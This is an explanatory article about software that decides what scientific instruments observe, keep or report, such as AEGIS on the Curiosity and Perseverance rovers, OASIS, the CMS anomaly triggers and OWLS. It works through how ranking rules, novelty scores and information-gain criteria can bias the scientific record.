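# Letting Machines Decide What Is Scientifically Interesting, and the Bias This Puts into the Record

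## What does a machine decide when it decides what is worth observing?

Scientific instruments can nearly always observe more than their operators have time, power or data capacity for, so someone has to choose what to observe. For most of the history of science, people chose through expedition plans, telescope schedules and target lists. Since about 2000, engineers have handed a growing share of these choices to software. Programs aboard Mars rovers pick rocks to analyse, and programs inside particle detectors pick collisions to save. AI research agents pick hypotheses to test, run experiments or searches, and report the results with little human direction. Later researchers may never have access to what such a program passes over, so its rule for choosing affects what they can conclude, sometimes in ways that nobody intended.

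The Perseverance rover landed in Jezero crater on Mars in February 2021. Its team normally sends commands once per sol, or Martian day, and when those commands include a drive, the rover stops somewhere that nobody on Earth has yet seen. SuperCam, an instrument on its mast, could start work immediately. It fires a laser at a rock a few metres away and determines the rock's chemistry from the light of the resulting plasma. But each laser point covers only a millimetre or two, and aiming it requires a picture taken from the new position. According to NASA JPL, which developed the rover's targeting software, hours of good light and available power often pass before the scientists receive such a picture. They can leave SuperCam idle during those hours, fire it blind at a preset angle, or let the rover choose a rock.

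Since 2022, the Perseverance rover's operators have routinely let AEGIS, an onboard targeting program, choose some of the targets that the SuperCam instrument measures. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a stretch of 83 sols and 2.44 kilometres in which SuperCam measured 112 targets, 56 picked by people and 56 by AEGIS. AEGIS picked its targets using a ranking rule that people had set before anyone had seen the ground.

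### Four decisions, and which mistakes anyone can repair

The phrase "deciding what is interesting" covers four decisions: what to measure, what to follow up, what data to send home or keep, and what to report. Whether anyone can repair a mistake depends largely on which of these decisions the machine got wrong.

When Perseverance chooses a rock, it decides what to measure. If the rover skips a rock, scientists have at most a few pixels of it in a navigation image and no chemical data. Unlike a passing storm, the rock stays where it is, so the mission could in principle go back. But a rover with kilometres still to cover has little time for that, and Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Science in Space* that a promising outcrop may be observable only during one particular traverse.

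Follow-up decisions come after a first look, when the machine chooses whether to examine the same target further. In *Concepts for Science Autonomy during Robotic Traverse and Survey*, Smith, Niekum and colleagues (2005) proposed a mode in which a rover on a long drive looks for promising features and decides whether any justifies a delay for a spectrometer reading or a closer visit. The opportunity ends when the rover moves on. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance, can extend a 10-second measurement to 40 seconds when the first reading triggers a rule, but Wang and colleagues note that its allowance of long measurements could run out before it reaches later points of interest. They add that when samples are scarce, another preparation step may irreversibly alter the evidence.

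Choosing which data to send home is usually the safest decision to delegate. If software only ranks data for transmission, scientists may later recover a wrongly neglected image from the rover's onboard storage, as Smith and colleagues observe. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a life-detection instrument designed to allow this kind of recovery. The instrument keeps low-priority data on board and moves any observation requested from the ground to the front of the queue.

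That safety lasts only as long as the data are stored. The CMS detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva cannot store most of what it registers. Its first filtering stage, the level-1 trigger, cuts 40 million events a second to 100,000 and discards the other 99.75 per cent. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the time allowed for this as 3.8 microseconds. "An event rejected online can never be recovered," writes Vami (2026) in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. So "what to keep" can be the easiest of the four decisions to correct or the hardest, depending on whether the hardware sets the remainder aside or deletes it.

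Choosing what to report differs from choosing what to observe because the unselected data remain available. In a CMS search for unknown heavy particles, physicists ran five anomaly-detection methods over collisions recorded between 2016 and 2018. Each method scored every event and kept the most unusual 1 per cent for analysis, and none found an excess above three standard deviations. If all five selected the wrong events, another team can score the same collisions again.

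A wrong report can still do lasting harm if it steers the next measurement. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 field study with Zoë, a desert rover whose software interpreted minerals and used the results to guide further exploration. The team's table of interpretations left out the possibility that kaolinite, a clay, had formed in soil, so the system repeatedly attributed the kaolinite it found to hot water. According to the study, another round of revision with the scientists would have exposed the omission. The spectra the rover had collected could still be reinterpreted, but there would be none for any site it skipped because of the mistake.

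Correcting a bad rule also requires someone to notice the mistake. In Chile's Atacama Desert in 2004, scientists working with Smith and colleagues wrote down priorities for a rover, and a human operator applied them in place of the software. One priority was to find rocks with an albedo (the fraction of light a surface reflects) above 0.9, because pale quartz there sometimes shelters photosynthetic microbes. As far as the team could determine, the area contained no rock that bright. They warned that a rover with such a rule might drive past the borderline rocks that would have shown the scientists their error.

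### Why anyone delegates the choice

Distance is the obvious reason to let a spacecraft choose what to observe. Signals take time to travel, communication windows are short, and people need hours to plan. McGuire, Ormö and colleagues report in *The Cyborg Astrobiologist* that the Spirit and Opportunity rover team needed 17 hours to prepare each Martian day's commands at the start of the mission, and still needed four to five hours in July 2004.

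Farther out, the tighter limit is the downlink, the transmission of data back to Earth. Designers of lander concepts expect 34 kilobits per second from Saturn's moon Enceladus and 48 from Jupiter's moon Europa, both slower than a dial-up modem. One microscope in the suite that Wronkiewicz and colleagues worked on produces as much data in a minute as the Enceladus mission could send during its whole time on the surface. They estimate that such instruments can generate 10,000 times as much data as a mission can transmit. Compression gains a factor of 10 to 50 before the loss becomes apparent, and optical links might add a factor of 40. Together they would gain at most a factor of 2,000, still short of the 10,000 needed.

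Some events end before anyone can request an observation. In *Integrating Machine Learning for Planetary Science*, Azari, Biersteker and colleagues (2020) write that observations of dust devils, storms or plumes are nearly impossible to schedule in advance. They propose searching the images on board and sending only the likely candidates, and argue that even an imperfect algorithm raises the fraction of valuable observations in the downlink. That is probably right, but the fraction covers only the observations that are sent. It doesn't show how many dust devils the algorithm missed, or whether those were fainter or smaller than the ones it caught.

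For telescopes on Earth, the obstacle is the volume of data. According to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026), the Rubin telescope in Chile collects about 10 terabytes a night and issues up to seven million alerts of changes in the sky. A person reading one alert per second without sleeping would need 81 days to read seven million, so automated systems called brokers sort them. If a broker overlooks an exploding star, Rubin's measurements of it still go into the regular public data releases, but astronomers lose the chance to point another telescope at it before it fades.

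### Population, rule, probability, record

The *population* is everything the scientists want to know about. A *selection rule* is the procedure, human or machine, for deciding which candidates to observe, keep or report. The *inclusion probability* of a member of the population is its chance of being selected. The *scientific record* is the selected observations and results that later researchers can use.

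Suppose a slope has ten rocks, eight dark and two pale, and a rover has time to measure two. If the rule is "take the palest", each pale rock has an inclusion probability of 1 and each dark rock has 0. The record then contains only pale rocks, and a reader who assumes it is representative will wrongly conclude that the whole slope is pale. If the rover instead chooses at random, every rock has an inclusion probability of 2 in 10. But 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain no pale rock, so more often than not the unusual material goes unrecorded.

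Which rule is better depends on the question. Taking the palest rocks is a good way to find the strangest material, but drawing lots is a better way to find out what the slope is made of. Problems arise when someone uses a record made for one purpose to answer the other question. This is especially difficult to correct when dark rocks have an inclusion probability of zero, because there are no measurements of them to weight. If each dark rock had even a small, recorded chance of selection, a statistician could later give extra weight to the few that were measured.

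The rule can also rank only the data it receives. A rock behind the camera has an inclusion probability of zero, however well the software ranks the rocks in view.

### People, schedules and orbits also select

People make these decisions too. The Kepler space telescope, which searched for planets by watching stars dim, could not transmit its full image with every exposure. As *Kepler Flares III* (2014) explains, it sent only the pixels immediately around targets that people had chosen. *Selection, Prioritization, and Characteristics of Kepler Target Stars* (2010) describes how they chose 150,000 stars from roughly half a million above a brightness limit, favouring those around which the telescope could detect an Earth-size planet. The rule was sensible for that purpose. According to *Exoplanet Science From Kepler* (2023), it also left few of the coolest red dwarfs on the list, although the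 team added some missed targets from other catalogues.

Some of the selection involved no judgement about stars. *The Stars Kepler Missed* (2021) compares Kepler's target list with the star catalogue of Gaia, a European space telescope. Of about 580,000 sufficiently bright stars in Kepler's field, only 379,000 fell on its light detectors, and the rest lay in the gaps between them.

Kepler is a favourable example, because its team published the selection rule and another telescope catalogued the stars Kepler had passed over. Field biology is often worse off. In *Sampling biases shape our view of the natural world*, Hughes, Orr and Ma discuss records that reflect where people can easily go, and note that an apparent trend can reverse once researchers account for sampling effort. Planetary missions also observe selectively. HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, returned images of only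 3 to 4 per cent of the planet's surface between 2006 and 2022.

A fair assessment therefore compares machine selection with the selection that would otherwise have taken place. Wang and colleagues add that any comparison with human targeting must give the humans the same images and decision time that the machine had. For Perseverance after a drive, the realistic alternative to machine selection is an idle instrument or a blind shot, rather than a geologist with a week to study the panorama.

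Software differs from human observers, and not all the differences count against it. A program applies its rule identically every time, so an error in the rule biases the record in the same direction on every sol. It also uses only the attributes people gave it. McGuire and colleagues built a wearable computer that searched only for the most uncommon regions in images of an outcrop. They observed that human geologists look at the odd parts first but also keep the common parts in mind, because they need both to explain how the rocks formed.

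Bias can also enter without anyone choosing it. CMS now runs two anomaly triggers, trained on randomly selected collisions, which save unusual events without reference to any particular theory. Vami reports that the rare and energetic Z boson stands out more strongly than more common particles in the events one of them saved. He takes this as a sign that the algorithm concentrates on what a physicist would find interesting. *DECADE* (2025), a proposal for improving such triggers, describes a drawback of the same tendency: existing methods favour high-momentum anomalies and catch softer ones less efficiently.

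However, a program specifies how observations are chosen far more exactly than a committee's judgement does. If engineers keep the version they flew, they can rerun it on archived images and list everything it would have rejected, which they can't do with the planning meetings of 2004.

### From meteorite hunting to research agents

In January 2000, Nomad, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University, examined 42 rocks on the Antarctic ice and identified five meteorites among them. OASIS, a later JPL system, combined recognition with planning. In tests with a rover in JPL's Mars Yard, it picked out rocks of interest and checked whether the schedule had time for a closer look.

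The first uses of onboard selection in space were narrow. The Earth-observing satellite EO-1 sent home summaries of what its observations contained, and software on the Mars rover Opportunity picked out images of dust devils. AEGIS followed on Opportunity in 2010, went into routine use on Curiosity in 2016 and reached Perseverance in 2022.

Meanwhile, laboratories on Earth were automating the choice of what to test. The robot scientist Adam ran yeast experiments to test machine-generated hypotheses, and its successor Eve selected chemical compounds for screening.

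The CMS anomaly triggers ran throughout 2024 and saved more than four billion events. ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the same collider, deployed its first such trigger for 2026, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026). Rubin began its ten-year survey in June 2026. Some Earth-observing satellites now choose their own scenes, and AI research agents choose among hypotheses, experiments and results to report. The population these agents choose from is the set of ideas they could have tested. No one has a catalogue of those ideas to check the agents' choices against, whereas astronomers had one for Kepler.

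## How can "interesting" be written as a rule?

Smith and colleagues argue that scientists can give a rover a set of priorities in advance, even though they can't name a particular rock on ground nobody has seen. Before software can apply a priority, someone has to express it as numbers that describe each candidate and a formula that ranks the candidates.

Castaño, Anderson and colleagues (2003), in *Techniques for Onboard Prioritization of Science Data for Transmission*, set out three formulas for JPL's OASIS project. The first ranks rocks by how closely they match a description from the scientists, the second ranks them by how unusual they are, and the third finds the most typical rock of each kind. The team's immediate aim was to decide which images to send to Earth first, but a high rank could also trigger a new measurement.

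### From a rock to a list of numbers

All three formulas work on a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that represents the rock. The 2003 software finds the rock by estimating the ground plane from stereo images and looking for objects that rise above it. It then measures the rock's albedo, texture and shape to build the vector.

Albedo here is the average grey level of the rock's pixels. The software measures texture with twelve filters, each of which responds to light and dark bands at one of three widths and one of four orientations. To measure shape, it fits an ellipse to the rock's outline and records how elongated the ellipse is, how badly it fits, and how unevenly the outline bends, which is a measure of angularity. Geologists use such features to infer a rock's history. A well-rounded rock may have travelled far in water, while an angular one probably lies near its source.

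These numbers are rough. The software did not correct albedo for shadow or the Sun's angle, so a pale rock in shade could register as a dark one. Because the texture filters depended on direction, a layered rock lying on its side got a different vector from an identical rock standing upright. The team knew about both problems and suggested remedies.

None of the three formulas can count a feature as interesting if the vector omits it. The images are greyscale, so a difference in colour or chemistry matters only if it also changes the rock's brightness or texture. The vector also omits position. Floods can sort rocks by size across a plain, and a geologist would value that pattern highly, but a single rock's vector can't show how many rocks are arranged. A rock that the software fails to detect has no vector at all. *OASIS*, by Castano, Estlin and colleagues, reports a test of a later detector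 on images from the Spirit rover, in which 92 per cent of the regions it labelled as rocks were rocks. But the detector missed so many others that they advise against using it to estimate rock abundance.

Distances between vectors make sense only if the features share a scale. OASIS therefore subtracted each feature's average and divided by its standard deviation, so that every number varied by about the same amount. But twelve of the numbers describe texture, while only two describe albedo and three describe shape, so texture dominates the distance unless someone adds weights to offset it. Castaño and colleagues had considered scaling each group separately, and they expected advice from scientists to improve the weighting.

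### Seven rocks, three rules

Suppose a rover sees seven rocks and rates each one's brightness and angularity from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Rock | Brightness | Angularity | Distance from target signature | Novelty score (two groups) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 7 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| E | 7 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
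| F | 8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

A *target signature* is a list of desired feature values, each with a weight. The software ranks rocks by their weighted Euclidean distance from it:

distance = √[ w₁ × (brightness − desired brightness)² + w₂ × (angularity − desired angularity)² ]

If the scientists want pale, rounded rocks, they might ask for a brightness of 9 and an angularity of 1, with both weights set to 1. Rock F is then closest, at a distance of √(1² + 1²) = 1.4. The weights can matter as much as the values. If the team asked for a brightness of 8 and an angularity of 7, G would be closest with equal weights, but F would be closest with a weight of zero on angularity. OASIS also let scientists click on a rock they liked instead of entering numbers, and the software then looked for similar ones.

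A ranking always has a top rock, even when nothing on the ground resembles the target. In the Atacama trial, where apparently no rock was as bright as the scientists had asked for, a ranking would have led the rover to the palest rocks available, while a cutoff would have led it to none. OASIS used a cutoff to decide whether to interrupt a drive. For ten test runs in JPL's Mars Yard, where most rocks are dark, the researchers brought in white ones and set the software to look for them. It missed six of 40, each of which had appeared in only one or two images, and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that a rover can find what people tell it to look for, at least when the target stands out from its surroundings.

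The *novelty score* needs no description from the scientists. In the simplest of OASIS's three versions, the software sorts the rocks into a fixed number of groups by a method called k-means. It assigns each rock to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its rocks, and repeats until the groups settle. A rock's novelty score is its distance from the nearest centre. With two groups, A, B and C settle around a centre at brightness 2 and angularity 7, and the other four around a centre at 7 and 3. G lies 3.0 from its centre and no other rock lies more than 1.4 from its own, so G comes first. (Another version picked out a piece of petrified wood that geologists working remotely had overlooked.)

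*Representative sampling* uses the same groups but takes the rock nearest each centre. It picks B for the dark, angular group and E for the pale one. If the rover can send only one, it sends B, because B sits exactly on its group's centre. The three rules therefore rank F, G and B first, respectively, using the same seven rocks and two features.

Choosing the number of groups is also a decision about what is interesting. If the same rocks are sorted into three groups instead of two, G is alone in its group. Its novelty score falls from 3.0 to zero, and A, C, D and F tie as the most novel. Representative sampling now returns B, E and G. OASIS fixed the number of groups before ranking began, although Castaño and colleagues suggested, as alternatives, estimating it from the data or having experts set it after seeing the rover's first images.

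Different rules can rank the same observation very differently. In *Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest*, Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues (2019) blended a mineral's spectrum into a single pixel of the Galileo spacecraft's infrared observations of Jupiter's moon Europa. They then compared how highly a target filter, two novelty detectors and random choice ranked that pixel. Both novelty detectors ranked sulfur in the top three on average. But ulexite, a mineral that contains water, looks much like Europa's icy surface. Its average rank was 283 under one novelty detector and 391 under the other, compared with 317 for random choice and 34 for the target filter. Small amounts of ulexite could even make a pixel look more ordinary. The target filter had a large advantage because the researchers had specified the mineral in advance, and on a real mission it would find ulexite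 only if someone had thought to list it.

### What random choice would miss

Castaño and colleagues argue against having a rover choose at random to avoid all these decisions. If a region holds several kinds of rock in unequal amounts, they write, uniform sampling will fill the downlink with the most common kind and may leave out the rarer kinds.

The arithmetic supports them, as it did on the slope of ten rocks. If one kind of rock makes up 5 per cent of a large field, a rover must sample 59 rocks at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. Few missions can spare that many measurements at one stop.

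They also describe the uniformly chosen set as "biased towards the dominant class". A statistician would object, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common each kind of rock is. Representative sampling loses that information, since it returns one dark rock and one pale rock whether the slope holds three dark rocks or three thousand. The rover could also transmit the size of each group, but those counts would leave out any rocks its detector missed.

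Representative sampling does not always include rare kinds either. In the seven-rock example, when the software sorts the rocks into two groups, it puts G, the only pale, angular rock, with the rounded ones. G then has no chance of being selected, whereas a single random draw would give it one chance in seven. The rule guarantees a place only to kinds that the software can tell apart using the features and number of groups it is given.

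### Valuing a measurement by what it would reveal

In representative sampling, an observation is valuable for what it tells scientists about the others. *Information-Optimal Selective Data Return for Autonomous Rover Traverse Science and Survey* (Thompson, Smith and Wettergreen, 2008) made that idea explicit by treating the downlink as a compression problem, in which the rover sends the subset of images most informative about the complete set. Statisticians have a more general version, *expected information gain*, which scores a measurement by how much it should reduce uncertainty about a stated question.

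Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give the definition. Let θ be the unknown that the scientists care about, ξ a measurement they could make, and y its result. They must supply a prior, meaning the probabilities they assign to θ beforehand, and a model of how likely each result would be for each value of θ. Then:

EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − average over y of H[p(θ | y, ξ)]

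H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is one bit for an even choice between two possibilities and zero when the outcome is certain. The formula takes the uncertainty before the measurement and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain afterwards, averaged over the results the model predicts.

Suppose the team believes that the pale, rounded rocks D, E and F are equally likely to be all quartz or all salt, and that the rover's laser identifies the mineral correctly nine times in ten. The uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Either result would shift the odds to nine to one, leaving 0.47 bits, so measuring any of the three rocks has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. A second reading with independent errors would add only 0.21 bits. Expected information gain accounts for both the instrument's reliability and what the team has already learned, which neither a target signature nor a novelty score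 does by itself.

The dark rocks score zero because the model predicts the same readings from them whether the pale rocks are quartz or salt. G also scores zero, because the team's model contains no hypothesis about pale, angular rocks, so no reading from G could change the odds. G might be the most important rock on the slope, but the formula counts only uncertainty that the model can represent.

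Rainforth and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms. The method captures uncertainty within a model but not doubt about the model itself, and it can get stuck repeating similar measurements. Their extreme example is fitting a straight line, where the expected gain is always greatest at the ends of the range. A rover studying how iron content varies with brightness would keep measuring its darkest and palest rocks. If the true relationship were a curve, the rover would have no measurements from the middle to reveal it. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* states that information-based criteria in general assume the hypotheses include the truth, and that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

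Two recent papers try to limit the damage. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice of measurement as a game in which nature picks the least favourable reality within a set distance of the model, and the experimenter picks the measurement that does best against it. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the standard Bayesian calculation with one built on a loss function. In its experiments, this could match the standard method when the model was right and tended to beat it when the model was wrong. Both approaches should help when the model is somewhat wrong. But the first protects only against errors within the distance that someone has to set, and neither offers an obvious way to value a kind of rock that nobody has imagined.

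### Combining value with variety

Later JPL software combines resemblance to a target with difference from earlier observations in a single score. One example is the software for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS), the prototype life-detection suite from which Wronkiewicz and colleagues drew their data-volume estimates. It gives each microscope recording a *science utility estimate* of how strongly its contents resemble signs of life, and a *diversity descriptor*, a vector for comparing recordings. It also gives each recording a data quality estimate, which falls when the recording fails checks for problems such as vibration or overcrowding.

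The software then fills the transmission queue one recording at a time, always taking the highest remaining score. With the algebra simplified, the score is:

priority = utility × (1 − α × similarity) × quality

Similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely a candidate matches the most similar recording already chosen. The setting α, also between 0 and 1, controls how much repetition lowers a candidate's score. For example, suppose one recording has a utility of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, while another has a utility of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1, and both are of perfect quality. When α is 0, repetition has no effect and the first scores higher, 0.9 to 0.4. When α is 1, the second scores higher, 0.36 to 0.18. The ranking changes at an α of about 0.74.

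Even at its maximum, α doesn't make the software search for variety alone, because the formula still multiplies everything else by utility. A recording unlike anything seen before still has zero priority if its utility is zero. To rank by diversity alone, the OWLS team had to run a separate mode. They compared the top ten of 41 laboratory recordings under each approach. Ranking by utility alone chose several near-duplicates full of swimming bacteria. Ranking by diversity alone brought in seawater samples with large, fast particles, and setting α to 1 produced a mixture. The team recommends giving diversity more weight once a mission has met its main goals, or when the definition of utility suits the environment poorly.

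That definition contains its own assumptions. For the microscope that looks for swimming cells, the software tracks each particle and estimates the probability that it moves under its own power. It multiplies this probability by the fraction of the recording for which it tracked the particle, then adds the five highest results and divides by five. A single organism that swims in view for the whole recording therefore scores at most 0.2, while five doubtful particles, each with a probability of 0.4, could score 0.4. The designers assumed that a properly prepared sample containing life would hold more than one organism. In their laboratory data, crowded samples inflated some low scores by 0.1 to 0.2, but not enough to displace the best recordings.

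To test the estimates, Wronkiewicz and colleagues compared the software's ordering of the 41 recordings with an ordering based on tracks labelled by hand. The rank correlation was 0.53, so roughly three pairs in four were in the same order in both. Both orderings used the same utility formula, so the test measures how well the software applies the formula but does not show whether biologists would have ranked the recordings that way.

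The quality term can also give an environment lower priority because it differs from the one the designers expected. During a field test at Mono Lake in California, the water held far more particles than they had allowed for. Crowding makes tracking unreliable, so a lower score was reasonable. The software logged the failed checks, and the scientists responded by diluting a sample.

Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues (2025) extended the scheme to several instruments in a package called SYNOPSIS, described in *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft*. They simulated a shortage of downlink using real data from 11 sites that the Curiosity rover had sampled with its laser. They based utility on manganese, a possible sign of past water, and the diversity descriptor on eight other oxides. With α at 1, a spectrum with a manganese score of 0.75 ranked third,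 ahead of two that scored 1.0, because its other oxides were more unusual.

SYNOPSIS delivered manganese-rich measurements much sooner than sending data in the order the rover collected them, especially among the first 20 to 40 items. That is almost guaranteed when manganese is both the basis of the ranking and the measure of success. The gain in diversity is more informative, but it was smaller and less consistent. With α at 0, diversity was sometimes slightly worse than with no ranking.

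SYNOPSIS also lets scientists write rules that link instruments. In the simulation, every close-up photograph started with a utility of 0.1, which tripled if any laser reading from the same target was rich in manganese. If no reading was rich in manganese, the photograph taken before the laser fired went to the bottom of the queue. The researchers note that software could score the photographs by their contents, but in this test the contents did not affect a photograph's place in the queue.

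## What has autonomous targeting done to the record from Mars?

AEGIS, which grew out of JPL's rover research in the early 2000s, points an instrument at whichever rock in view best matches a target signature. There is good evidence that it has given the Curiosity and Perseverance missions measurements they would otherwise have lacked, some of them important. It is much less clear whether selecting rocks this way has also given scientists a skewed picture of Martian rock, because nobody appears to have published the comparison that would show it.

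### From picture to laser shot

After a drive, the rover's navigation cameras take a stereo picture in a direction the operations team chose in advance. A program called Rockster then searches the picture for rocks. Estlin, Gaines and colleagues explain in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* that Rockster finds places where brightness changes sharply, links them into contours, and cuts the contours into smooth fragments. It then joins fragments whose ends lie close together and looks for closed outlines.

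*Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) reports that engineers built Rockster to find loose rocks on sand or gravel, but that it turned out to work on many kinds of geological target. Government Executive (2017) reports that it sometimes includes a rock's shadow in the outline, which would make the rock look darker than it is. A false detection can also waste a laser measurement, so the team usually runs Rockster in a mode that produces fewer false detections but also finds fewer targets overall.

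For each outline, AEGIS calculates brightness and elongation much as OASIS did, and adds the distance from the rover and several measures of size. It also divides the square of the perimeter by the area, a ratio that rises as the outline becomes more ragged. Filters then remove candidates that are too small, too far away for the laser (about seven metres on Curiosity), or too close to the Sun or the rover's body.

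AEGIS ranks whatever is left. In the version that Estlin and colleagues designed for Curiosity, each candidate's score is a weighted sum:

score = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is a feature value. The scientists set α to +1 if they want high values of that feature and −1 if they want low ones, and they set β between 0 and 1 according to how much the feature matters. Suppose they want rocks that are bright, with a weight of 1, and low in angularity, with a weight of 0.5. Among the seven invented rocks ranked earlier, F comes first with 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 7. G is nearly as bright but angular, so it scores 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 4. The dark, angular rock A comes last with 1 − 0.5 × 7 = −2.5.

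Unlike OASIS's distance formula, this formula has no desired value, only a preferred direction. If the scientists wanted a medium-grey rock, they would have to use filters to remove the brighter and darker ones. The flight software may be more flexible than the original design, since Francis and Estlin say it ranks targets by their similarity to an optimum set of values.

Finally, the rover aims its laser at the top-ranked target. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* describes a run on 14 July 2016, after Curiosity had driven 13 metres. The team had set AEGIS to look for bright outcrop (exposed bedrock) rather than the darker rocks, which tended to be loose in that area. Within half an hour of the rover taking the picture, its laser instrument, ChemCam, had measured nine points on the chosen rock. The image analysis and ranking take 150 to 450 seconds on the rover's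 133-megahertz processor.

### What the success rates count

Curiosity's team used AEGIS 54 times between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, according to *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) explains that two of those uses only corrected the aim at a target people had chosen, which leaves 52 in which AEGIS chose the target.

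In *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), Francis, Estlin and colleagues counted *preferred targets*, those made of the material the science team had asked for. That material was outcrop, according to *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017). They compared the result with the rate expected for *blind targets*, points that the rover measures at a preset angle without anyone having looked at what is there. JPL has since published rates for a longer period.

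| Curiosity's driving | What counts as a success | AEGIS | Expected from blind targeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 km in the first year | Preferred material | Over 93% | About 24% |
| Sols 1343–2830, about four years | Preferred material | Over 86% | Under 20% |
| Sols 1343–2830, about four years | Outcrop or other rock | Over 90% | Under 40% |

If the first rate counts each of the 52 selections once, AEGIS missed at most three times. With numbers that small, the difference between 93 and 86 per cent may be due to chance. The expected rate for blind shots also fell, so the preferred material may have been scarcer on the ground covered later.

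AEGIS clearly does more than avoid soil. In the longer period, nearly all of the rocks it chose were the preferred kind, whereas perhaps half of the blind shots that hit rock would have hit that kind. This estimate is rough because JPL gives limits rather than exact rates, but the profile evidently has a strong effect on which rocks the laser measures.

The denominator in each case is the set of targets that AEGIS chose. Suppose the rover stops in front of a pale slab of bedrock and twenty dark loose rocks. If the team has asked for bedrock and AEGIS picks the slab, the run counts as a success, even if one of the loose rocks is a meteorite. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the 93 per cent as a measure of how reliably AEGIS delivers requested material, not of how well it makes discoveries.

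The same percentages give some idea of how far AEGIS shifts the sample. In the first year, about 76 per cent of blind shots would have hit something other than the preferred material, compared with less than 7 per cent of AEGIS's selections. AEGIS therefore cut the share of other material to about a tenth of what blind shooting would have produced. The team wanted that result, and people could still choose other material themselves, but the AEGIS targets are far from a representative sample of the ground.

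Perseverance has no published success rate of this kind. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) report that AEGIS has performed well on that rover and ends up measuring soil in a small minority of cases, but they give no percentage.

### How much of the record AEGIS chose

The split was even over the whole of Perseverance's 83-sol drive from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel, but it varied a good deal from plan to plan. The team prepared 48 plans, or sets of commands, and included AEGIS in 45. In 35, AEGIS chose at least half of the targets that SuperCam measured with its laser, and in 12 it chose all of them. Without AEGIS, those 12 plans, a quarter of the total, would have produced no laser measurements of rock chemistry unless the team had resorted to blind shots.

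The share was high because the mission was trying to cover ground quickly. People choose targets from pictures taken at the rover's current position, so SuperCam has to measure those targets before the next drive begins. On a long traverse, driving takes up most of the plan and leaves little time for these measurements, but AEGIS can still choose targets in the hours after the drive. By September 2024, AEGIS had chosen 170 targets for Perseverance, a third of them on this drive.

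As a result, the share of targets chosen by people varies from place to place. People chose half of the targets on this drive, and they probably choose a larger share where the rover stops to investigate a site in detail. If a geologist finds that the rocks along a traverse differ from those at a site where the rover stayed for weeks, part of the difference could come from whether people or software chose the targets.

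By 11 May 2026, JPL had counted 596 AEGIS targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. Curiosity's total is about one target every six sols over ten years. JPL does not give the number of human-chosen targets for the same periods, so AEGIS's share of either rover's record is unclear.

### A standing preference for pale bedrock

Before every run, the team can change the ranking weights, the filters and Rockster's settings, which AEGIS's developers together call a *scene profile*. The team could ask for outcrop on one run and for dark or light loose rocks on another, according to *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*, an early account of the Curiosity version by Francis, Estlin and colleagues.

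Perseverance's team has found that one profile works well enough across different terrains to stay in use for long periods. This default favours light-toned outcrop because bedrock on the rover's route is usually paler than the regolith, the loose material around it. Where bedrock is scarce, the profile commonly selects a loose rock instead.

According to the 2024 paper, where the only loose rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow, Rockster may outline a patch of pale regolith between them, and the default profile will select that patch. This happens more often where rocks are sparse, and apparently also where the ground has a rough texture, perhaps because Rockster finds more edges there. The measurement isn't wasted, since SuperCam's scientists sometimes choose to measure regolith anyway. But small dark rocks can be passed over whether or not there is bedrock.

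Estlin and colleagues chose brightness as a feature partly because how a rock reflects light can reveal something about its minerals. A rule that favours pale rocks may therefore favour some minerals over others, even among pieces of bedrock. Measured brightness also depends on the lighting, so the strength of this effect could change with the time of day.

AEGIS occasionally selects nothing. In one case, Perseverance finished a self-guided drive on a slope. The slope tilted the camera upwards as it pointed west, and the Sun appeared in the picture. Rockster found very few targets in the glare, and the filters rejected all of them because the stereo distances were unreliable. SuperCam therefore took no measurement. For the rest of that drive campaign, the operators generally pointed the camera away from the west.

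One lost measurement hardly matters, and the operators' remedy was reasonable, but it also changed which rocks AEGIS could consider, for a reason unrelated to geology. This would bias the record only if the rocks west of the rover's stops differed systematically from the others. That seems unlikely on most drives, though it could happen if the rover were following the edge of a rock unit.

### More measurements, and what turned up in them

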